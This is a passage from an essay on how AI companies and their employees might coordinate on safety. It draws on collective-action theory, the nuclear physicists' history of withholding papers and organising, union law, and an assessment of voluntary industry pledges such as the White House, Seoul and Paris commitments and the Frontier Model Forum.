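A quorum of four companies is useful only if four are enough to achieve the aim. If four companies test their models properly, their products are safer whatever a fifth does. But four companies that refuse a military contract achieve little if a fifth can fill it. For refusals, organisers therefore need to find out which companies could take the work that others turn down, not just how many have agreed to refuse.

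The calculation also fails when the same pressure reaches everyone. The Pentagon made its "any lawful use" demand to all its AI suppliers, and each acceptance made the next refusal harder. Suppose nobody presses a group of five companies in four years out of five, and all of them hold. In the fifth year a government presses them all, and each holds with probability 0.5. Each company's average is still 0.9, but in the year of pressure the chance that at least four of the five hold is only 0.19. An organiser who judged the members by their record in quiet years would greatly overestimate their chance of holding under pressure.

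A quorum protects a coalition from problems that affect only one member, such as a new owner or a shortage of cash. To protect itself from a threat its members share, the coalition has to choose members who differ in their customers, investors and home countries.

### When one person's threshold decides the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed how one person's decision leads to the next. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

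If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first rioter still breaks the window, but one rioter is no longer enough to persuade anyone else to join. That small change reduces the riot from 100 people to 1. A coalition can depend on one person in the same way, and that person need not be the leader. The failure of a joint position also doesn't prove that the members did not care about it, since 98 people in the changed crowd were as ready to act as before.

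A group of five companies with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same weakness. If the company with threshold 1 appoints a more cautious chief executive who wants two others to move first, four of the five stay silent. With thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, any one company can drop out and the other four will still act. An organiser therefore gains more from finding another company willing to go first than from adding one that will join only after others have.

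A cascade, in which each organisation's move prompts the next, is hard to distinguish from separate reactions to the same news. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Each announcement may have prompted the next, but all four companies had also been through the same summer of alarming incidents. The endorsement also required little of them on the day, so it shows their thresholds for speaking, which are presumably lower than those for stopping work.

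### What small numbers make possible

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups provide shared benefits more easily than large ones, partly because one member may gain enough to pay for everyone. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $4 million and is worth $10 million to the industry as a whole. A company that receives half of the benefit gains $5 million, so it will pay for the tests alone. If ten companies split the benefit equally, each gains only $1 million and none will pay for the tests alone. Olson also expected the largest members to pay more than their share. His theory predicts an unfair but workable arrangement for AI, in which one or two leading companies fund joint tests and research and smaller rivals use the results for free.

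Olson was less hopeful about firms that try to restrict a market together. A firm outside the agreement can expand to take the business members give up, so nearly every firm must join, and each firm can hold out for better terms. Agreements to refuse a customer or slow development face this problem. xAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms early, was in the position of Olson's outsider.

To find out what makes cooperation last, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation canals for generations, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described eight features that the successful ones tended to have in common.

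| Ostrom's design principle | A possible equivalent for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the companies and models that the agreement covers |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Duties that grow with a model's capabilities |
| A say in the rules for those who live under them | Votes for members, and perhaps for their staff |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Inspectors who report to all members |
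| Graduated sanctions | A warning at first, expulsion at the end |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A ruling within days on whether a contract crosses a red line |
| Freedom from outside authorities to organise | Permission under competition law |
| Several layers for large systems | Company, industry and international bodies, each with its own tasks |

The coalition of February 2026 had almost none of these features, so Ostrom's work would have predicted its collapse even though its members agreed on the goal. Her evidence does not transfer perfectly, because villagers who share a canal can watch each other's fields and expect their grandchildren to be neighbours, whereas AI companies work in secret and their technology changes within months. A mild first sanction, which makes sense when someone takes too much water, also makes less sense when a single violation could do irreversible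 damage.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A conditional commitment removes the risk of standing alone. Employees could sign a letter in confidence with a trusted outsider, who publishes the names only if, say, 50 people have signed by a certain date. This would work for the second of Granovetter's crowds. Fifty of its members have thresholds of 49 or less, so they can safely sign on the first day. Once their names appear, the person with threshold 50 joins, then the next, until all 100 have signed. A quorum of this kind solves an assurance game, but it doesn't stop a company from breaking its word after publication, so a prisoner's dilemma still needs a penalty.

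Companies can also make their restraint depend on each other's test results. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work and other developers should pause related work. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In its simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

In the safety policies that companies have adopted, a rival's conduct can have the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check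 that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but was still applying it on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified a model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with weaker commitments that depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, contains three such commitments. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace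 all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or are dramatically accelerating AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
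- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The policies set opposite burdens of proof. OpenAI's restraint applies unless it confirms that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if it can establish that they have all behaved well. The situation that most resembles a race, in which several companies are close together and one is careless, falls between Anthropic's first two cases. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

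Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The repeated game gives a further argument for the change, since rivals have a reason to hold only if they would lose something by defecting. A company that promises to hold whatever they do lets them collect 8 in every round. A promise also does little good if nobody expects the company to keep it under pressure. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment at least lets the others see that the rules have changed.

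The objection to such clauses is that one defector can free everyone. If each of five companies stays bound only while the other four do, the arrangement needs unanimity, and its chance of surviving is back to 0.59. If a careless newcomer appeared, OpenAI could relax its requirements in response, and Anthropic, now unsure that all its competitors are safe, would no longer have to match them. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can go, but staying slightly above the lowest standard gives little protection if that standard keeps falling. The companies also judge for themselves whether a rival's conduct has freed them from their commitments, and a company that wants to release a model will be inclined to decide that it has.

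Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had given up a commitment not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous. Around the time Anthropic dropped that pledge, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. By the end of November, however, Anthropic had delayed a model without such help, which lends the critics some support.

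Conditional promises are probably unavoidable among rivals, but their terms could be much better. A clause could let a company relax its commitment only after several major competitors had defected, only as far as their conduct required, and only for a fixed period, after which the full rule would return. Someone other than the company should decide whether the condition is met. Anthropic largely accepts this last point in its policy, where it writes that the best arrangement would probably have third parties judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

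## Giving employees of different companies a standing body

Employees are often the first to know when their company is loosening a commitment, and they can act together without waiting for their employers to agree. Their largest joint action of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. More than a thousand people signed it in a day, but they had no organisation that could use the signatures afterwards.

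### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for and left behind

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over the work of developing AI. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks this helped attract so many signatories, because people could sign without endorsing a pause or any particular view of how dangerous AI is.

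The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories (867 named and 267 anonymous). The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the statement. Besides Amodei, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

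Mowshowitz reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who compared the list on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares are small, although well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. xAI was notably absent. About a quarter of the signatories kept their names from the public, compared with half in February's letter on military use, "We Will Not Be Divided". Signing was probably safer this time because senior executives had also signed and the request went to the government rather than employers.

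The signatories disagreed about what should follow from the statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of civilisation. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. Ambiguity works for a single statement, but people who disagree this much need a procedure for deciding what to ask for next.

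By early December the signatories had not announced an organisation of their own, though Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had supported their statement. In September the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had written beside his signature that labs should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. Both appeals were addressed to companies, and the employees had no representatives who could be invited to take part.

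### A secretariat that keeps the list

The cheapest remedy is a small permanent office, independent of the companies, that keeps a verified list of employees between crises. The organisers of an open letter usually start from nothing. They have to write a text, check that signatories work where they claim to, and protect those who want to stay anonymous. An office could do most of this once. If a company signed a disputed contract or shortened its safety tests, the office could put a question to everyone on the list within a day and publish the answers by company.

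The body should also count the people who disagree. An open letter records only its supporters, so nobody knows whether the 96% of staff in Trask's figures who did not sign "Pacing the Frontier" opposed it, had not heard of it or were afraid to sign. A secret ballot would at least distinguish staff who opposed the letter from those who were afraid to sign it.

The list endangers the people on it, because a hacker or a court order could expose them. Dividing the work between two organisations would help protect them. The first checks that a person works at, say, OpenAI and certifies an anonymous voting token. The second counts the votes without learning any names. With blind signatures, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, the first organisation cannot later recognise the tokens it certified, so even the two together could not match a vote to a name.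 These measures give little protection in a team of six, so the office should publish totals only for large groups.

If 1,300 members each paid $500 a year, the secretariat would have an annual budget of $650,000, enough for a few staff without any company's money. Members would also have to elect the people who speak for them, or the coalition would again depend on whoever happened to run the secretariat. Even a well-run secretariat can only report what employees think and cannot make a company act on it.

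### A union

A union can put more pressure on an employer, but the law limits how it can use that pressure. In the United States, section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The Supreme Court ruled in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this protection can cover appeals to legislators and support for workers at other companies, but that some causes are too remote from people's interests as employees to be protected. A joint letter about dangerous working hours clearly qualifies, but one about the pace of AI development might not.

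The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, and the Supreme Court has excluded managers too. The Act therefore does not protect the executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier", or many team leaders. These people often know the most about a model or a contract.

Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they generally don't have to bargain over which customers they serve. Employees who publicly criticise a product risk dismissal. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute with their station, handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Act also doesn't protect partial strikes, in which people stay at work but refuse certain tasks, so engineers who together turned down one Pentagon project but continued their other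 work could lose their jobs.

A union could partly avoid these limits by bargaining for a right to refuse military work without being punished. Such a right concerns assignments and discipline, so it is much closer to an ordinary working condition than a demand to cancel the contract is. If enough specialists used it, the company would struggle to staff the project.

The Alphabet Workers Union, which started in January 2021 with a few hundred members, admits contractors as well as Google's own staff. It did not seek recognition from Google as the representative of a majority, so Google had no duty to bargain with it. In 2023, members who worked on YouTube Music as contractors voted 41 to 0 to unionise, and the federal labour board held that Google was their joint employer. Google refused to bargain and went to court, and the workers lost their jobs in early 2024 when the contract for their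 work ended. They did not get a collective agreement, even though their vote was unanimous and their demands were about pay and conditions, which the law covers.

Members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind in Britain voted in April 2026 on seeking recognition for it and another union, Unite, and 98% were in favour. Only union members voted (Fortune, 2026), so the result does not show what most of DeepMind's staff wanted. The members wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, and to restore its old promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools. They also hoped to make DeepMind the first frontier AI lab in the world with a recognised union, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google rejected the request for recognition in May but offered to meet the unions through ACAS, Britain's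 public conciliation service (Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

Recognition would not give the unions a veto over Google's contracts. When British law compels an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters, which include how an employer allocates work. A right to refuse assignments is closer to an employment matter than a ban on military customers is, and DeepMind's staff would have a better chance of winning it.

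### A professional society

A professional society can set rules for its members no matter who employs them. If its code forbade work on autonomous weapons without human control, a member who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still be bound by it. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, already has a code of ethics and can expel members who violate it. But nobody needs to be a member to train an AI model, so expulsion is a weak penalty.

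Medicine shows that professional discipline can be effective when people's livelihoods depend on it. The American Medical Association has long forbidden doctors to take part in executions, but it does not issue medical licences. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it would withdraw its certificate from anaesthetists who took part in lethal injections. This rule had force because many hospitals require the certificate, so a doctor who helped at one execution could lose their career.

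State medical boards control licences, but a government can prevent them from enforcing a ban on a service it wants doctors to provide. When North Carolina's board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so, because state law required a doctor to be present.

A society can also give in to a powerful customer. In 2015, an independent investigation by the lawyer David Hoffman found that officials of the American Psychological Association had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's ethics rules on interrogations loose. The association's governing council then voted to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. Officers of an AI society who worked for Pentagon suppliers would face the same temptation.

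The nearest AI equivalent of the anaesthetist's certificate would be a qualification for the people who sign a model's safety report, if insurers or large customers required it. It would cover only a small part of the workforce. The society would also have to be careful about what else it put in its code, since the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding in 1978.

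### Money and legal help for people who refuse or report

An employee who objects alone needs a lawyer and an income more urgently than a professional code. In 2024 a group of current and former AI employees accused OpenAI of using aggressive tactics to keep people quiet, including nondisparagement agreements for departing staff (Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). OpenAI had already told former employees, after the terms became public, that it would not enforce those agreements.

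California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. It covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a violation or refuse to take part in one. Neither law protects someone who refuses lawful work on moral grounds, as was the case for most employees who objected to the Pentagon's contracts.

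A fund could pay for legal advice before a person speaks out and for living expenses afterwards. It would be especially useful to foreign staff, because a worker on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave.

No fund could match what frontier companies pay in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, two months before his equity vested (Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Full compensation might also be unwise. People believed Coxon partly because he had given something up, and critics could dismiss a researcher whose lost equity had been replaced in full by a campaign group. It makes more sense for the fund to pay enough to prevent financial ruin, perhaps a year's ordinary salary, than to cover the whole loss.

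Objectors also need a way to find each other. Psst.org, a non-profit, lets workers deposit concerns in an encrypted "safe", where lawyers can look for matching reports. Two engineers who each noticed part of a problem can then come forward together, which is safer and usually more convincing than doing so alone.

### How physicists learned to withhold papers

None of these forms has yet maintained a joint position in AI under serious pressure. Nuclear physicists maintained one in 1940, after a first attempt failed in 1939, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

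In early 1939, physicists had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. On 2 February, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about this danger. He said American physicists were discussing whether to withhold such results from publication, and promised to cable if they reached an agreement.

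No cable came for almost two months. By March both groups had detected the extra neutrons. Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published first, in *Nature*, on 18 March. Szilard meanwhile persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to hold back the New York results. At the end of the month Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, and that the journals delay printing them. Patrick Blackett, in Britain, expected journals there to cooperate.

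Joliot's group answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late. Szilard's promised cable had never arrived, and the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. The group also wanted credit for its discoveries and believed in open science. On 22 April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. By then the Americans had given up and released their own papers. Within days of the April paper, German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

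Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, tried again in the spring of 1940 through the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. The council set up a committee on scientific publications, and Breit ran its uranium section. He asked editors to send him any manuscript on fission. Committee members read each one by post and advised the editor whether to hold it. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson still published an important paper that June, reporting element 93, the step before plutonium. British physicists protested, and such leaks soon stopped. Louis Turner's paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into bomb material reached the *Physical Review* in May 1940 but did not appear until 1946.

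| | Szilard's appeal, 1939 | Breit's committee, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A few physicists, by letter and cable | A committee of a national scientific body |
| Who had to agree | Every leading laboratory in at least three countries | American authors and journal editors |
| Credit for withheld work | Proposed, but never in operation | Journals kept the date of receipt |
| What a dissenter could do | Publish at once | Look for an editor willing to ignore the committee |

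The war did much to end the competition to publish. Germany invaded France in May 1940, Halban and Kowarski fled to Britain in June, and the group that had refused in 1939 stopped competing for publications. American physicists now had a clear enemy who might use their results, and the US government began to fund uranium research. In game theory terms, the war probably turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because publishing first was no longer worth the danger.

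The committee's role was limited, though. The United States stayed neutral until December 1941, and the scheme was voluntary. Many physicists would have been willing to withhold results in 1940 without Breit, but each would have had to judge alone which results were dangerous and trust that rivals were holding back too. The committee replaced those separate decisions with a routine that no longer depended on Szilard's persistence.

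AI companies can train and sell a model without a journal's approval, so employees would need to find another step that no company can skip. The physicists' withholding of papers was also easy to detect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### From site groups to a lasting lobby

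After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, scientists at the bomb project's sites in Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York formed separate associations. They might have stayed separate without the May–Johnson bill, which reached Congress on 3 October. The War Department had drafted the bill, which allowed serving officers to run the new atomic energy agency and set long prison terms for scientists who broke security rules. The House committee at first held only one day of hearings on the bill.

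Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leaders of the project supported the bill, but many of the scientists who had worked under them did not. At the start of November the site groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), describes scientists taking turns to work in a small Washington office, where they explained nuclear physics to senators and journalists and recruited civic, religious and labour groups as allies. They supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. When an amendment threatened to give the military a strong say over the civilian agency, they helped raise a public protest that weakened the amendment. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, placed atomic energy under five civilian commissioners.

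The federation was only one cause of that result, since Truman had turned against the May–Johnson bill and McMahon wanted the issue for himself. The Act also kept severe secrecy rules, and the federation did not achieve its larger aim, international control of atomic weapons. But the organisation survived, soon admitted scientists from outside the bomb project, and became the Federation of American Scientists. Its membership fell after the bill passed, but it kept an office and a name that later scientists could use.

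Employees of AI companies could copy several of these steps. The atomic scientists first formed groups at each site, then opened a shared office when they had a single bill to contest. They did not wait for their most famous colleagues, who were on the other side. Organising was easier for them in one respect, because the war was over and many were returning to universities. AI researchers who organise usually still need their jobs. Their employers also compete with each other, unlike Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

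### Leaving or staying

Some employees decided in the autumn of 2026 that they could do more from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned less than two weeks later, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) reports that David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October because he thought it was not showing "the level of care" the technology needs.

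Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views, according to Antonin. It also prompted a colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, to agree publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. But earlier resignations had passed almost unnoticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that the summer's security incidents and mathematical breakthroughs had since made people more receptive. If that is right, the next resignation could easily have much less effect.

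On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave their companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. Such behaviour seriously weakens the case for staying, because insiders who never object contribute nothing to a coalition.

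At the end of October, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) made the case for staying. Alexander supports working for a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks the best remaining hope is that cautious companies reach the most advanced systems first and use their lead for safety research, which requires good safety teams. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the world should prepare for both outcomes. He replies that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously help, and that moderate versions of the strategy probably improve the chances even without a pause.

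Leaving has a more immediate drawback for a coalition. "We Will Not Be Divided" accepted only current employees, so anyone who resigns could not sign another letter with the same rule. People who leave over principle also tend to be the most willing to act, and without them a protest may never start. The economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how complaints become less effective when the people who care most about quality leave first.

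How much is lost when an employee resigns depends on the job and on where the person goes. A company can probably replace one researcher who trains models, but an outsider cannot replace a safety engineer who reads the incident reports. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, where knowledge of how a lab works is still useful. A standing body could reduce the loss further by letting people remain members after they resign.

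Hirschman also argued that the threat of leaving makes complaints more effective, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Although they were defending their chief executive and valuable shares rather than a safety rule, their conditional commitment worked without anyone having to leave.

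A secretariat could hold similar pledges to resign, which would take effect only if a company crossed a stated line and enough colleagues had also pledged. The difficulty is finding jobs for the people who resign. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit lab that Bengio founded. At $500,000 a year per researcher, with nothing spent on computers, that would employ 200 people for two years.

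## Judging the pledges and joint bodies AI companies already have

AI companies have signed joint pledges since 2023, and six of them pay for a permanent organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Four questions help to judge how far such an arrangement can hold a company to its word:

- Who wrote the text? Companies that draft their own promises tend to promise what they already do.
- Who checks? If no outsider has access, a breach usually becomes public only through a leak or an accident.
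- What happens to a company that breaks its promise?
- Who can change the terms? If a company can rewrite its promise alone, the promise may last only as long as it is convenient.

The four tests of an institution apply to organisations, but these questions work for a one-page pledge too.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

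The commitments filled three pages and included no standard for deciding whether a company had kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House also set up no way to monitor compliance. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which would have required little of a company behind the frontier. In its one change to the terms, the White House extended them for the September signatories to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

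At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of commitments. The group was more international than the first and included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to describe the level at which the company would consider risks intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

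The deadline made it easy to see who was late. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit and published its final framework that August. But each company chose its own limits and could revise them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. Nobody had the job of deciding whether that change was compatible with what Anthropic had signed in Seoul.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

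Wang and her colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the text. For the promise to empower safety teams, for example, a company earned one point if it named such a team and published something indicating that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

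The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Scores varied widely by subject.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% |
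| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The study's abstract gives 17% for the security of model weights. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero.

The high score for labelling is inflated because half the companies did not make audio or image models and received the points automatically. The other half still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored far lower on testing for dangerous abilities, which matters much more for a joint position on safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk on the White House's list.

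A company could score low without breaking its pledge, because the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight subjects and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. But the researchers were generous in other ways. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores also do not show whether the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models.

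The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may not have caused their higher scores, because it admits only companies that already have a record of safety work. The researchers also awarded one of the 30 points largely for membership, which accounts for about three percentage points of the gap.

Wang and her colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, fit each company's role and require evidence that the public can check, such as a progress report after six months. The newest pledge largely does not meet these standards.

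### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. xAI did not sign either. Google, Meta and xAI had signed President Trump's accord in Washington in September, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier companies to sign both.

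The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says others may still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. It is unclear whether Sakana withdrew or one of the lists is wrong.

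The texts also differ. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, which the White House pledge also lacked. The signatories did not set up a secretariat that could settle which text they had agreed to.

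Developers' firmest promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that continuing to refuse is consistent with its existing practices.

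The signatories only "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format, which would make companies much easier to compare, but the declaration sets no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help employees more than any of the companies' promises if governments provide them.

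| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | The US government, in talks with the companies | The British and South Korean governments, in talks with the companies | The participants in a process led by France |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody, though anyone can read the published frameworks | National authorities where they have standards, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
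| What happens on a breach? | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Who can change the terms? | The White House widened the scope for later signatories | Each company sets and revises its own limits | No agreed procedure |

The signatories of the Paris text promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise could become important as countries pass laws. For now it adds little in a country such as Britain, which signed the declaration but has no legal right of access to the models.

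### The Frontier Model Forum

Unlike the pledges, the Frontier Model Forum has a staff, a budget and regular meetings. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A new member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The existing members decide whom to admit.

Each member also appoints one director. Most of the six directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy or public affairs for their companies. In *Our purpose* (2023), the Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The current account of its governance, in *Our mission*, mentions only an executive director and the board, whose members all represent companies and are not free to put the public's interest above their employer's.

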